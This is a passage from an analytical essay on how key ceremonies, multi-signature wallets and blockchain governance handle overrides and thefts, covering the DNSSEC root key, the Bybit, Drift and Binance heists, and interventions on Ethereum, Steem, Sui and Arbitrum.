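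PTI also keeps encrypted backups of the KSK at both sites. Secret sharing divides the key to these backups among seven other volunteers, and any five can rebuild it. As the table of risks shows, requiring five people instead of three makes collusion harder but leaves less room for lost shares. PTI needs the KSK every few months, so it uses the 3-of-7 rule to make finding enough officers easy and relies on the safes and staff to make collusion harder. It should almost never need to rebuild the backup key, so it can require five. Each of the seven must prove once a year that they still have their share. A similar check just before the IACR's election might have revealed the missing key in time to make a new one.

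### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, one of the safes would not open. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* explains that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, had a locksmith drill out the lock, which took about 20 hours because the drilling triggered its defences. PTI held the ceremony four days late, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) notes that the ceremony could have moved to the replica site in Virginia. The second site protected against this accident without weakening the quorum.

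The pandemic was a harder problem because it affected all the officers at once. They live in different countries so that they are difficult to corrupt together, and now they could not travel. Without a ceremony, the existing signatures would have run out and resolvers that check them would have begun rejecting answers in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options:

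- Hold the ceremony in Virginia as planned.
- Hold it on another date with the three officers from that site who lived in the United States.
- Hold it with staff only, in California.
- Stop signing the root, and ask resolver operators all over the world to switch off their checks in time.

ICANN's board considered the last option highly unlikely and expected it to cause widespread outages. By then, PTI was preparing for the third option. It initially planned to either borrow three officers' box keys or drill the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected, in a reply on a mailing list for DNS engineers, that opening the boxes without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

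Four officers lent their keys, wrapping them in opaque material, sealing them in tamper-evident bags and sending them to four different members of staff, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). On 23 April, seven people in protective clothing held the ceremony in California. The officers watched online and could check that the bags were still sealed before anyone opened them. They could also object during the ceremony, but staff had everything they physically needed to continue anyway.

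The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign quarter by quarter, the last of them in November, according to Pavez (2020). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the next ceremony, in February 2021, also covered nine months. Signing further ahead protects against another emergency but gives the outsiders fewer occasions to refuse.

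Before the pandemic, ICANN had designed both sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster. It also controlled the rules. On 6 April an internal committee of ICANN and PTI representatives changed the practice statement to permit the new procedure, and the board approved the plan ten days later. Neither step legally required public consultation, but ICANN consulted the officers, the auditor, Verisign and several mailing lists. Its board acknowledged that a ceremony without outsiders present might dilute trust. ICANN itself decides when an emergency justifies such a ceremony, whereas some blockchains leave emergency decisions to an elected council.

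I think this override was reasonable because it was announced in advance, had the officers' cooperation and took place on camera. But a future management with worse motives could amend the rules in the same way, and outsiders would have to rely on noticing the change.

### Replacing the key

Replacing the KSK takes years because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key first, whereas an organisation that loses an election key can make a new one the next day. PTI generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and published it in the root in January 2025. Many resolvers adopt a new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days, but others need a software update or a manual change of settings. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) therefore allowed nearly two years before the switch. Shortly before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers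 that supply such data had adopted the new key.

PTI switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. PTI will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete it that April.

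The old key had been in use since 2018, about eight years, although IANA expects under its policy to use a key for about five. ICANN attributes the delay first to the pandemic and then to a change of HSMs, which forced PTI to generate a new key. IANA's list of ceremonies shows that PTI had already generated one, KSK-2023, which never came into use.

Because replacing the key is so slow, Davies suggested in 2020 that PTI might publish a standby key in advance, in case the main one became unusable. PTI would have to store it somewhere else, or the same disaster could destroy both. Resolvers would already trust the standby key, so if that place were less secure than the existing sites, a thief would go there first. More sites outside the United States would make it easier to hold a ceremony when borders close, but each would stand unused for longer, giving an intruder more time before the officers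 next looked inside.

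## Multi-signature approvals that thieves obtained: Bybit, Drift and Binance

A quorum can fail even when its members are honest and have kept their keys safe. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, about $285 million from the trading service Drift in April 2026, and about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, in October 2026. In each case, the thieves obtained signatures made with the real keys, and they do not appear to have copied any wallet's key.

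Bybit and Drift each used a multisig, a wallet or contract that acts only when a required number of keys have signed. The computers that jointly keep the blockchain, a public record, check the signatures and carry out the instruction if enough of them are valid. They cannot check whether the signers meant to approve it, and usually nobody can reverse it. A valid signature shows only that somebody used a particular key on particular data, though people tend to assume that the key's holder saw what the data would do, understood it and still agrees.

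### Bybit: a false page on every screen

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a "cold" wallet, one whose keys stay off the internet. Moving money out required at least three signatures. The signers coordinated through a web page from Safe, a widely used multi-signature service. One signer proposed and signed a transfer, and the page then showed it to the others for approval.

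*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how attackers used a Safe developer's computer to alter the code of Safe's page for approving transactions. The page still worked normally for Safe's other customers. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers opened it to approve what looked like a routine transfer to the company's everyday wallet. The page sent a different transaction to their signing devices, collected the signature, then restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw a routine transfer too.

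The transaction they signed changed the wallet's rules and paid no one. A Safe wallet is a small program that looks up its rules, including the number of signatures it needs, in a second program whose address it stores. The transaction replaced that address with that of a program the attackers had written. The three signers had unknowingly removed the three-signature rule, and the attackers could then empty the wallet, which held more than 400,000 ether.

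The signers had another chance to notice. Each used a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps the key and has its own screen, which an altered web page cannot change. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a device that can display such transactions would have shown:

| Field | Routine transfer | What the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| To | address of Bybit's everyday wallet | address of the attackers' program |
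| Value | amount of ether | 0 |
| Data | empty | long string of hexadecimal digits |
| Operation | 0 | 1 |

An operation of 0 means the wallet sends something to another address. An operation of 1 means the wallet runs the code at that address and gives it full control over the wallet's memory, so the signers should have rejected the transaction when they saw a 1. But Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction of the same type on 14 January, to move a different token. A value of 0 is also normal in token transfers, because the amount is inside the data field. The attackers had also given their program's function the same name as an ordinary transfer. The display standard labels each field but doesn't decode an instruction packed inside one, so a signer would have had to interpret the hexadecimal by hand.

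Some devices cannot show even the fields, so their owners have to "blind sign". Fireblocks, which sells a competing product, says that Bybit's signers blind signed on Ledger devices. Rivas and colleagues also conclude that the signers trusted the web page and did not check the message carefully. They add that designers should expect this. Someone who regularly approves transfers and sees an unreadable string every time will eventually stop looking at it.

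### One event that deceives every approver

All of Bybit's signers used the same signing page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out. The odds for key holders who fail independently do not apply to people looking at the same false screen. Let c be the chance that a single event deceives every approver at once, and let q be the chance that a thief deceives enough of them separately. Then:

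```
risk = c + (1 − c) × q
```

The second term is never negative, so the risk cannot fall below c, however large the quorum. Suppose c is 1%, and a thief has a 2% chance of deceiving any given approver separately:

| Rule | Separate deceptions (q) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 1.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 1.008% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% | 1.000006% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 5-of-7 makes q about 18,000 times smaller but removes only about a tenth of the total risk. Keeping the 2-of-3 rule and halving c would bring the total down to 0.62%. These percentages are invented, and c is not steady like a disk failure rate, because an attacker who learns that seven people rely on one web page will concentrate on that page.

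A separate display helps only if people can read it. Suppose the shared page again has a 1% chance of being false, but three signers also check their own devices, and any of them who notices a mismatch stops the transaction. If the devices show hexadecimal, each signer might have a 90% chance of missing the mismatch. All three would then miss it 73% of the time, which leaves a risk of 0.73%. If the devices instead show "replace this wallet's rules", each signer might have a 10% chance of missing it. All three would miss it only 0.1% of the time, and the risk falls to 0.001%. The quorum is useful again, because each signer now checks something that the attacker does not control. (This assumes that the signers' lapses are independent. A hurried team would do worse.)

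### Drift: approvals signed in advance

Drift is a trading and lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Solana blockchain. A five-person "Security Council" controlled its settings, and any two members could change anything with immediate effect.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires soon after signing unless somebody submits it. An optional feature called a durable nonce removes the expiry, which is convenient for people who sign offline. It also means that a signer who has second thoughts cannot withdraw the signature. Only whoever controls the associated nonce account can cancel it. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs what an attacker made of this:

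- **11 March 2026:** The attacker withdrew funds to create a worthless token called CVT. Over the following weeks, the attacker traded it back and forth to give it an apparent price of about $1.
- **23 March:** Four durable nonce accounts appeared on the blockchain, two of them linked to council members. By then, at least two of the five had signed transactions that the attacker could hold back and use later.
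- **27 March:** Drift reorganised the council because a member was changing, which happened to invalidate those signatures.
- **30 March:** Another such account appeared, linked to a member of the new council. The attacker had two valid signatures again.
- **1 April:** Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal. About a minute later, the attacker submitted two transactions in quick succession and became the service's administrator.

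The attacker then made Drift accept CVT as collateral, inflated the token's price and loosened the withdrawal limits. Using the worthless token as collateral, the attacker took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

BlockSec attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading requests. It suggests that the reorganisation may have helped the attacker, because members expect unfamiliar administrative requests during one. The members did not understand what they had approved or know when it would take effect.

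An attacker can also collect signatures one at a time if they never expire. Suppose an attacker sends all five members ten rounds of misleading requests, and each member has a 2% chance of signing in any round. If signatures expire between rounds, two members have to sign in the same round, and the chance of that happening at least once is 3.8%. If signatures last, the two members can sign in different rounds, and the chance rises to 23%. Drift's reorganisation worked like an expiry date, but only once, and the attacker recovered in about three days.

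Expiring signatures or a 3-of-5 rule would have made the theft harder, but only a timelock, an enforced delay between the approval of a change and its taking effect, would have given the other council members time to block it. The reorganised council had no timelock. A 24-hour delay would have made the transfer of control visible on the blockchain for a day before the attacker could use it. The delay has to start when the approval reaches the blockchain, because a delay that started when the members signed would have run out while the attacker was still holding the signatures.

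A timelock also depends on somebody watching. The suspicious nonce accounts of 23 March were public for nine days, and apparently nobody at Drift acted on them. A pending change of administrator would have been much easier to recognise, and software could have flagged it automatically.

### Binance: a signing system that trusted the wrong request

An exchange the size of Binance has too many withdrawals for three people to approve each one, so software signs the payments to customers. These payments come from "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet. The safety of those wallets depends on which requests the signing system accepts.

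Within hours of the theft, Binance reported in its *Security Incident Update* that an attacker had apparently used an engineer's laptop to reach a container on the company's servers and had submitted unauthorised withdrawals from there. Binance had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. It published a longer report on 3 November 2026, which *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length.

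The attackers began preparing in June, when an engineer who helped run Binance's wallet systems clicked on a search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work the engineer and some colleagues did. In September, a different engineer who was looking for a new job interviewed with a company that did not exist. At the end of the interviews, the supposed employer assigned a coding exercise, which the engineer downloaded onto a work computer. The exercise contained malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

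On 20 October, the attackers used this second computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer they had deceived in June, whose new machine held an access token that let its holder start containers on the company's servers. On 29 October, they logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to start a container, and ran a malicious script from it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the script targeted the wallet-signing service.

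The thieves thus used the AI tool to get from one employee's computer to those of two others. According to Binance, the tool did not approve or sign the transfers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had more access than it needed.

According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the transfers bypassed Binance's usual withdrawal process. The signing service seems to have treated a request from inside the company's systems as already checked. A gate like Google's, which blocks unreviewed software from starting on sensitive services, could have stopped the attackers' container. But the attackers already controlled two wallet engineers' computers, so they might also have been able to supply the reviewer's approval.

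The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP, worth roughly $290 million. *币安惊魂夜*, 龙's Chinese-language reconstruction from blockchain records, cites an analyst's count of about $6.3 billion leaving wallets on eight blockchains in about 40 minutes. Dividing the money among many wallets did not limit the loss, presumably because the same signing system served them all. In the arithmetic of shared causes, c was the chance that an attacker would reach that system, and the attacker did not then have to deceive a quorum of people.

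An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to suspend withdrawals, but money kept leaving until 23:56, nearly four hours after the theft began. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the suspension could not stop every unauthorised transfer, and that Binance had to develop new procedures to revoke the permissions the attackers had obtained.

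Those permissions used a recent Ethereum feature that lets a program control an ordinary wallet. Shortly before 20:21, the attackers submitted 50 authorisations that Binance's signing system had issued for one large wallet. Less than three and a half minutes later, their program transferred out 167,464 ether, about 1.6 billion units of the dollar-backed token USDT and dozens of other tokens. 龙 explains that the program needed no further signatures from Binance once an authorisation was in force. Closing the company's withdrawal desk therefore had no effect on it. Somebody had to cancel the authorisation on the blockchain itself, and Binance had no routine for doing so. The feature explains only part of the theft, because other Ethereum wallets lost money through ordinary transfers, as Tomlin (2026) notes in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*.

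Binance promised to cover customers' losses. By early November, other organizations, including companies that issue dollar-backed tokens and the council that oversees the Arbitrum blockchain, had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. They could do this because they had kept their own override paths. Ordinary customers also lost the ability to withdraw their assets. EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026) reports that the exchange announced four weeks after the theft that it had restored withdrawals.

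### What the remedies cost

Bybit's signers gave away control of their wallet's rules, Drift's council members gave away the administrator's role, and Binance's signing system gave a stranger's program control of a wallet. All three approvals transferred control rather than making a payment. A company may pay customers all day but rarely needs to change who controls a wallet, so it could require more signatures, different signers and a delay for such changes without slowing its daily business much. At Binance, these requirements would have stopped only part of the theft.

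A separate display costs little compared with the sums at stake. A signer needs a device or a second computer that decodes the transaction with software from a different supplier, and a few more minutes for each approval. The company also has to keep that software up to date, because people will learn to ignore a display that often fails to decode legitimate transactions. Separate displays would not have helped at Binance, where no person was reviewing the transactions.

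Rivas and colleagues suggest using a simpler wallet to make transactions readable. Bybit's cold wallet needed to send ether and a few tokens, so a contract written for that purpose could have left out the operation that the attackers exploited. A device could then have shown each request as a plain sentence with an amount and a recipient. The company would give up flexibility and have to rely on its own code instead of a product that many outsiders have examined. If the contract had no way to change its rules, fixing a bug would also require moving all the money to a new wallet.

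Limits enforced outside the signing system are the most promising remedy for hot wallets. Heffernan (2026), in *Binance*, argues for fixing in advance what each key may authorise and checking transactions against those rules separately from the signer. If an independent check had capped XRP transfers at $20 million an hour, the attackers could have taken at most $80 million in the four hours they had, instead of $290 million in four minutes.

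The check must have its own key, and the wallet must reject any transaction without that key's signature. At Bybit, the attackers sent the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves, so they would have bypassed a check that existed only in the company's software. The people who approve payments must also be unable to lift the withdrawal limits. Drift had such limits, but the attacker had become the administrator, who could change them.

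A withdrawal cap hurts customers most when their exchange is rumoured to be in trouble. Many of them try to withdraw at once, and if the cap stops payments, the exchange looks much like an insolvent one. Somebody will need the power to raise the cap then, and a thief will try to deceive that person. If the checking system breaks down, nobody can withdraw anything.

Delays cause a similar problem in emergencies. A day's wait is unacceptable for ordinary withdrawals but would be only a minor nuisance for a cold wallet that moves money on a schedule. When a rule change repairs a bug that thieves are already exploiting, a 24-hour timelock gives them another 24 hours, and the published repair shows everyone else where the bug is. Designers can let a small council skip the delay, but two deceived members of a council like Drift's could then immediately hand over everything.

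A better division of powers lets the council pause the service immediately but makes it wait before doing anything else. A thief who tricks its members into a pause gets no money. But customers lose access to theirs until somebody lifts the pause, so pausing still needs a quorum, and preferably a time limit.

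## Blockchains that overrode their own rules: Ethereum, Steem, Sui and Arbitrum

On a blockchain, usually nobody can reverse a payment or move money out of an account without the account's key. But the people who keep a blockchain running have sometimes agreed to break that rule. They did so on Ethereum in 2016 and on Sui in 2025, both times to recover stolen money. A council that oversees the Arbitrum network did it twice in 2026. On Steem in 2020, two groups used similar powers against each other in a fight for control, though nobody had stolen anything.

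### How a rule without an operator can change

The computers that maintain a blockchain, called nodes, each keep their own copy and check the signature on every payment. Some nodes, called validators or miners depending on the chain, collect payments into blocks and add them to the record. If one of them adds a block with an unsigned payment, the other nodes reject it. No company can switch this check off, because it runs on everybody's machines.

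But people choose which software their machines run. Suppose the developers publish a version whose only change is to move Ann's coins to Bob at block 500 without her signature. If everyone installs it, the coins move. If only some people do, the network splits at block 500. The updated nodes accept the unsigned payment, while the others reject it and add a different block after block 499. A change that old software rejects is called a hard fork. Anyone who held coins at block 499, apart from Ann and Bob, now holds the same number on each chain. Traders decide what each chain's coins are worth, and validators have little reason to work on a chain whose coins nobody wants.

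Developers, validators and holders each have some power over the rules, but none can change them alone. Freezing money takes less agreement than moving it, because a validator may leave any payment out of its blocks without breaking a rule. If enough validators ignore an address, its owner still has the key but cannot spend anything.

### Ethereum, 2016: the DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. People bought its tokens with ether and would vote on its investments. In the spring of 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

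When a member withdrew ether, the program mistakenly sent the payment before reducing the member's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with another program, which responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the balance changed. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), the attacker took about 3.6 million ether (a third of the fund), then worth $50–60 million.

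The stolen ether went into an offshoot of the fund, whose rules kept it locked for about four weeks, giving Ethereum's developers time to respond. They first proposed a freeze, under which miners would ignore any transaction that moved the fund's ether. Shortly before it was due to start, researchers pointed out that an attacker could flood miners with transactions that they could identify as forbidden only after a lot of computing. Miners would then have to discard the transactions without collecting a fee. The developers dropped the freeze, and the remaining choices were a hard fork or doing nothing.

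The fork took effect on 20 July. The new software moved the fund's ether, including the stolen part, into a simple contract that refunded the fund's members. The earlier blocks did not change, so the blockchain still records the theft, followed by a transfer that no signature authorised. Travers Smith nevertheless describes the fork as rewriting the blockchain's history.

Before the fork, a website polled ether holders and weighted their votes by how much they held. About 87% of the weighted vote was in favour, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took part, so the recorded support came to a little over 4% of the supply. The poll was not binding, but it influenced the default setting in the most widely used Ethereum software. People who installed the update supported the fork unless they opted out.

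Supporters of the fork argued that everyone could see this was a theft, and that the chain's users were entitled to agree on a remedy. The fork also took nothing from bystanders. Ethereum was barely a year old, and its developers planned to give voting power to people who locked up ether, so a thief with more than 4% of the supply could have become one of the most powerful participants.

Opponents replied that the fund's terms gave its code precedence over any description of it, so the attacker had arguably done only what the contract allowed. They saw the fork as a bailout for investors in one large project, several of whose backers were close to Ethereum's developers. They argued that smaller victims of faulty programs could expect no such help, and that if the community could undo one payment, governments would ask it to undo others.

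Opponents could also refuse to take part. Some miners kept running the old software, an exchange began trading the old chain's coins within days, and that chain survives as Ethereum Classic. Holders of ordinary ether had the same balance on both chains, and the thief kept the stolen ether on the old one. A small chain is easier to attack, and in 2019 and 2020 attackers gathered most of Ethereum Classic's mining power, replaced recent blocks in a record that supporters had wanted to keep unalterable, and spent the same coins twice.

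Ethereum's users have not repeated the rescue. In November 2017 an accident locked more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and a proposal to release it failed the next year after a majority opposed it in a similar poll. Calls to reverse the Bybit theft of 2025 also failed. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) reported two days after the Binance theft of October 2026 that the attacker still held more than 420,000 ether.

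### Steem, 2020: voting with customers' tokens

Steem is a blockchain for blogging, on which popular posts earn tokens. Token holders elect twenty main validators, called witnesses, and seventeen of them must agree to a hard fork. Each holder can vote for up to thirty candidates, and all of the holder's tokens count toward each one. A side with 51 of 100 tokens can therefore give 51 votes to each of twenty candidates and take every seat.

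Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, had kept roughly a fifth of the tokens. It had indicated it would spend them on development and not use them to elect witnesses, but nothing in the software enforced this. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company and its tokens. The witnesses did not trust him to keep the promise, and about ten days after the purchase they installed software that stopped those tokens from voting or moving.

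On 2 March Sun's side voted out all twenty witnesses with the help of the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. Steem users can vote only with tokens they have locked up, so the exchanges locked up their customers' deposits and voted for Sun's candidates. The new witnesses released the company's tokens. Binance's chief executive said the exchange had believed it was approving a routine upgrade, and Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days. Recovering the customers' deposits took longer, because Steem released locked tokens in weekly instalments over thirteen weeks.

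The election counted votes by token. The exchanges held the keys to their customers' tokens, so they cast the votes, even though the customers bore the risk of a badly run network. A k-of-n rule has the same weakness if one custodian holds keys for several of the n parties.

The old witnesses won back some seats, but neither side could reach seventeen. On 20 March many of Steem's developers and users left for a new chain called Hive. They copied the accounts, posts and balances but left out the tokens held by the company and by some accounts that had supported Sun's witnesses.

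People who moved to Hive still owned their old tokens on Steem, where the witnesses could seize them. In May 2020 the witnesses used a hard fork to take about 23.6 million tokens, then worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to people who had opposed the takeover. Someone with access to the account that received the tokens then sent them to another exchange, with a note asking it to return them to their owners.

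### Sui, May 2025: two named transactions

Sui's validators also vote in proportion to their stake, the tokens that they and their backers have locked up. On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited faulty arithmetic in Cetus, the largest trading service on Sui, and took about $223 million. The attacker moved about $60 million to other blockchains, but the validators trapped the rest by adding the attacker's addresses to a list of senders to ignore. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test* reports that they used a configuration file, without a vote or a change to the chain's rules. A Sui transaction needs approval from more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can block one.

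The freeze kept the money from the thief but did not return it to its owners. Mysten Labs, the company that develops Sui, published a draft change that would have let a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the draft within hours after users objected.

Cetus then asked for a vote, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, agreed to run it. The validators voted publicly, and holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another one during the vote. The foundation left out its own stake. The proposal would pass if more than half of the stake voted yes or no and more stake voted yes than no, so yes votes from slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have been enough. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the foundation closed the vote early, after two days. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162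 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that less than 1% voted against.

The upgrade gave nobody a general power to spend other people's money. For each of the thief's two addresses, it listed three items:

- the thief's address;
- a second address, which could act in the thief's place;
- the hash of the one transaction for which it could do so.

A validator's software could hash any transaction from the second address and check whether the hash was on the list. If it wasn't, the software would require the thief's signature as usual.

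The money, about $162 million, was to go to a wallet that needed four of six signatures to make a payment. Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two keys each, so no organisation could spend the money alone. OtterSec was to check each payment against the published repayment plan, and the foundation would sign only if one of the others could not.

This is about as narrow as an override can be, but the limit applied only to that upgrade. Validators could later approve another upgrade with a different address. The foundation also published the vote before anyone had written the two transactions, because the wallet's address was not yet final. Voters therefore approved a plan, and anyone who wanted to check the transactions' hashes had to read the software before installing it.

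The withdrawn draft had contained much the same mechanism. The vote added the validators' consent, though it is hard to tell how freely they gave it. The foundation said that neither it nor Mysten Labs could control validators. Blockworks notes that a validator needed 30 million Sui tokens, then worth about $114 million, and suggests that this made a strong hint from the foundation hard to ignore. It also quotes Marc Zeller of the lending service Aave, who predicted that Aave would never open on Sui.

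### Arbitrum, April 2026: acting as the thief

Arbitrum One processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and posts the results there. Contracts on Ethereum hold the money that users have moved to Arbitrum and pass messages between the two networks. Whoever can replace those contracts can change Arbitrum's rules without any validator or user having to install new software.

The theft that led to the April freeze happened elsewhere. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. Whenever rsETH moved between blockchains, a single outside verifier had to confirm that the backing existed. On 18 April attackers got that verifier to approve a false message and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. They used the tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from Aave and other lenders. LayerZero, which supplied the messaging system, blamed KelpDAO for relying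 on one verifier. KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default setting, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

About $71 million of the proceeds reached Arbitrum, where twelve elected people form a Security Council. Any nine can replace the core contracts immediately. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how they used this power on a contract called the Inbox, which delivers messages from Ethereum and labels each one with its sender:

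1. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that let the council choose the sender's name.
2. It sent a message in the name of the thief's address, ordering a transfer of 30,766 ether to a new address.
3. It put the original Inbox back.

All three steps were part of one Ethereum transaction, which had to succeed or fail as a whole, so nobody else could use the altered Inbox between steps. The council did not need to forge a signature, because Arbitrum relies on the Inbox to identify the sender of such messages. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) explains that comparing the Inbox before and after the transaction would have shown no difference, but the replacement left permanent entries in Ethereum's event records.

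Accounts differ on the date of the freeze. The council's post gives it as 11:26 p.m. US Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block had published its report 23 hours earlier, and The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the same hour on 20 April. The post probably combines the Eastern time with the date in Europe, where it was already the 21st. The freeze came about two days after the theft. One member said the council spent "countless hours" in between debating the technical, practical, ethical and political questions.

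### Was it an emergency?

Holders of Arbitrum's ARB token, collectively called the Arbitrum DAO, vote on changes to its written constitution. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows the council to act without delay only in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise the chain. The council must publish a full report afterwards, and the token holders can reduce its powers or abolish it. The constitution also advises against electing more than three candidates from one organisation. Four members can block a decision, so following this advice prevents any one organisation from having a veto.

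Some of the council's other interventions plainly fit that wording. In October 2025 it fixed a bug in the network's software about two hours after the foundation notified it, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 it took nearly three days to review and fix a flaw in the timelock that delays governance decisions, according to a later foundation post. The KelpDAO case was different, because Arbitrum's software was working correctly and the thief was using it like anyone else. The council had to read the constitution's example very broadly to call that a security emergency.

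Many people who replied to the council's post thanked it and then asked for written criteria. One asked whether the authorities have to request a freeze, since the council had acted with input from law enforcement. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the power to impersonate any address is not limited to recovering stolen money, and asked what would have to happen before Arbitrum gave it up. Another called for a policy defining who may request an emergency action and which conditions justify bypassing a vote.

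Capozzalo and Russo (2026), in *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*, propose that a council act only on triggers that outsiders can verify, such as a published method for tracing money to a sanctioned group. Token holders would then have to approve the freeze by a deadline, or it would end automatically. Under Arbitrum's April freeze, by contrast, the ether stays where it is until a vote releases it. Travers Smith points out that investigators could trace stolen money to the wrong person. On Arbitrum, that person would have to persuade the token holders to return the money, through a procedure that takes at least 42 days.

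### What became of the money

Aave, KelpDAO and others proposed using the frozen ether to compensate the victims. On 1 May a lawyer posted court papers on Arbitrum's discussion forum that barred the DAO from moving the ether, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. The lawyer's clients were families with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea, which Unchained puts at more than $877 million before interest. Investigators had linked the theft to a North Korean group, so the families argued that the ether was North Korean property and that they could collect it.

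Aave asked the court to lift the order. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) quotes its argument that "a thief does not own what he steals" and adds that nobody had proved the link to North Korea. According to The Defiant, the court later that month let the token holders vote on sending the ether to Aave but did not decide whether the families could still claim it.

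The families had no practical way to reach the ether while only the thief could move it. Once the council took control of it, a court had someone to address. An English case had gone further. After thieves took about $320 million from a service called Wormhole in 2022, some of the money ended up in Oasis, a financial application. The High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to take the money back using a known flaw in the application's code. The company had apparently never meant to have this power, but the court could still order its use. Travers Smith expects that courts may also make orders against people who take part in a blockchain's governance, and that each case will depend on how much control they actually have.

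### The second freeze

The council used the same method on 30 October 2026, about four hours after the Binance theft began. It took 8,426 ether and 74.56 million ARB, together worth roughly $30 million. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, reports that this freeze renewed the argument over who controls Arbitrum's upgrades.

ARB tokens also carry votes. A constitutional vote needs at least 150 million ARB in favour or abstaining, and the thief had taken half that number. Given what happened on Steem, a thief or an exchange could plausibly vote with the tokens it held.

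Binance asked for the assets back on 5 November. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance expected the process to take about 49 days and promised to cover the council members' legal costs and losses without limit. The release would again temporarily replace the Inbox, this time after a vote. By early December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, just above the minimum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Meanwhile, a court in Abu Dhabi had given holders of assets from the theft six weeks to hand them over, and Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

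### Who could act, and who could leave

| | Who had to agree | How fast | Limits published in advance | Way out for objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Most miners, exchanges and users | 33 days | None | Keep the same balance on the old chain |
| Steem | 17 of 20 elected witnesses for a hard fork | 17 days from Sun's purchase to the takeover | An informal promise by the company | Move to Hive, unless its founders had excluded the account |
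| Sui | Over a third of stake to freeze, over two-thirds to move | Freeze the same day, vote complete in a week | None; the foundation wrote the voting rules for the occasion | Sell, or move assets to another chain |
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 council members | Two days in April, four hours in October | "True security emergency", with a report afterwards | Withdraw to Ethereum, but without advance notice |

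Of the four blockchains, Arbitrum had the clearest written limits and needed the fewest people to act. After an ordinary vote on a software change, users have about 18 days to move their money to Ethereum before the change takes effect. An emergency action gives them no time. This is unavoidable for a freeze on any blockchain, because notice long enough for honest objectors to move their money would also let the thief do so.

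Arbitrum users can still leave after seeing what the council is willing to do, but they have less protection than opponents of Ethereum's 2016 override had. Those opponents could reject the decision and keep their coins on a chain where it had never happened. Arbitrum users can't do this, because the council controls the contracts that hold their money.

### A rule or a policy?

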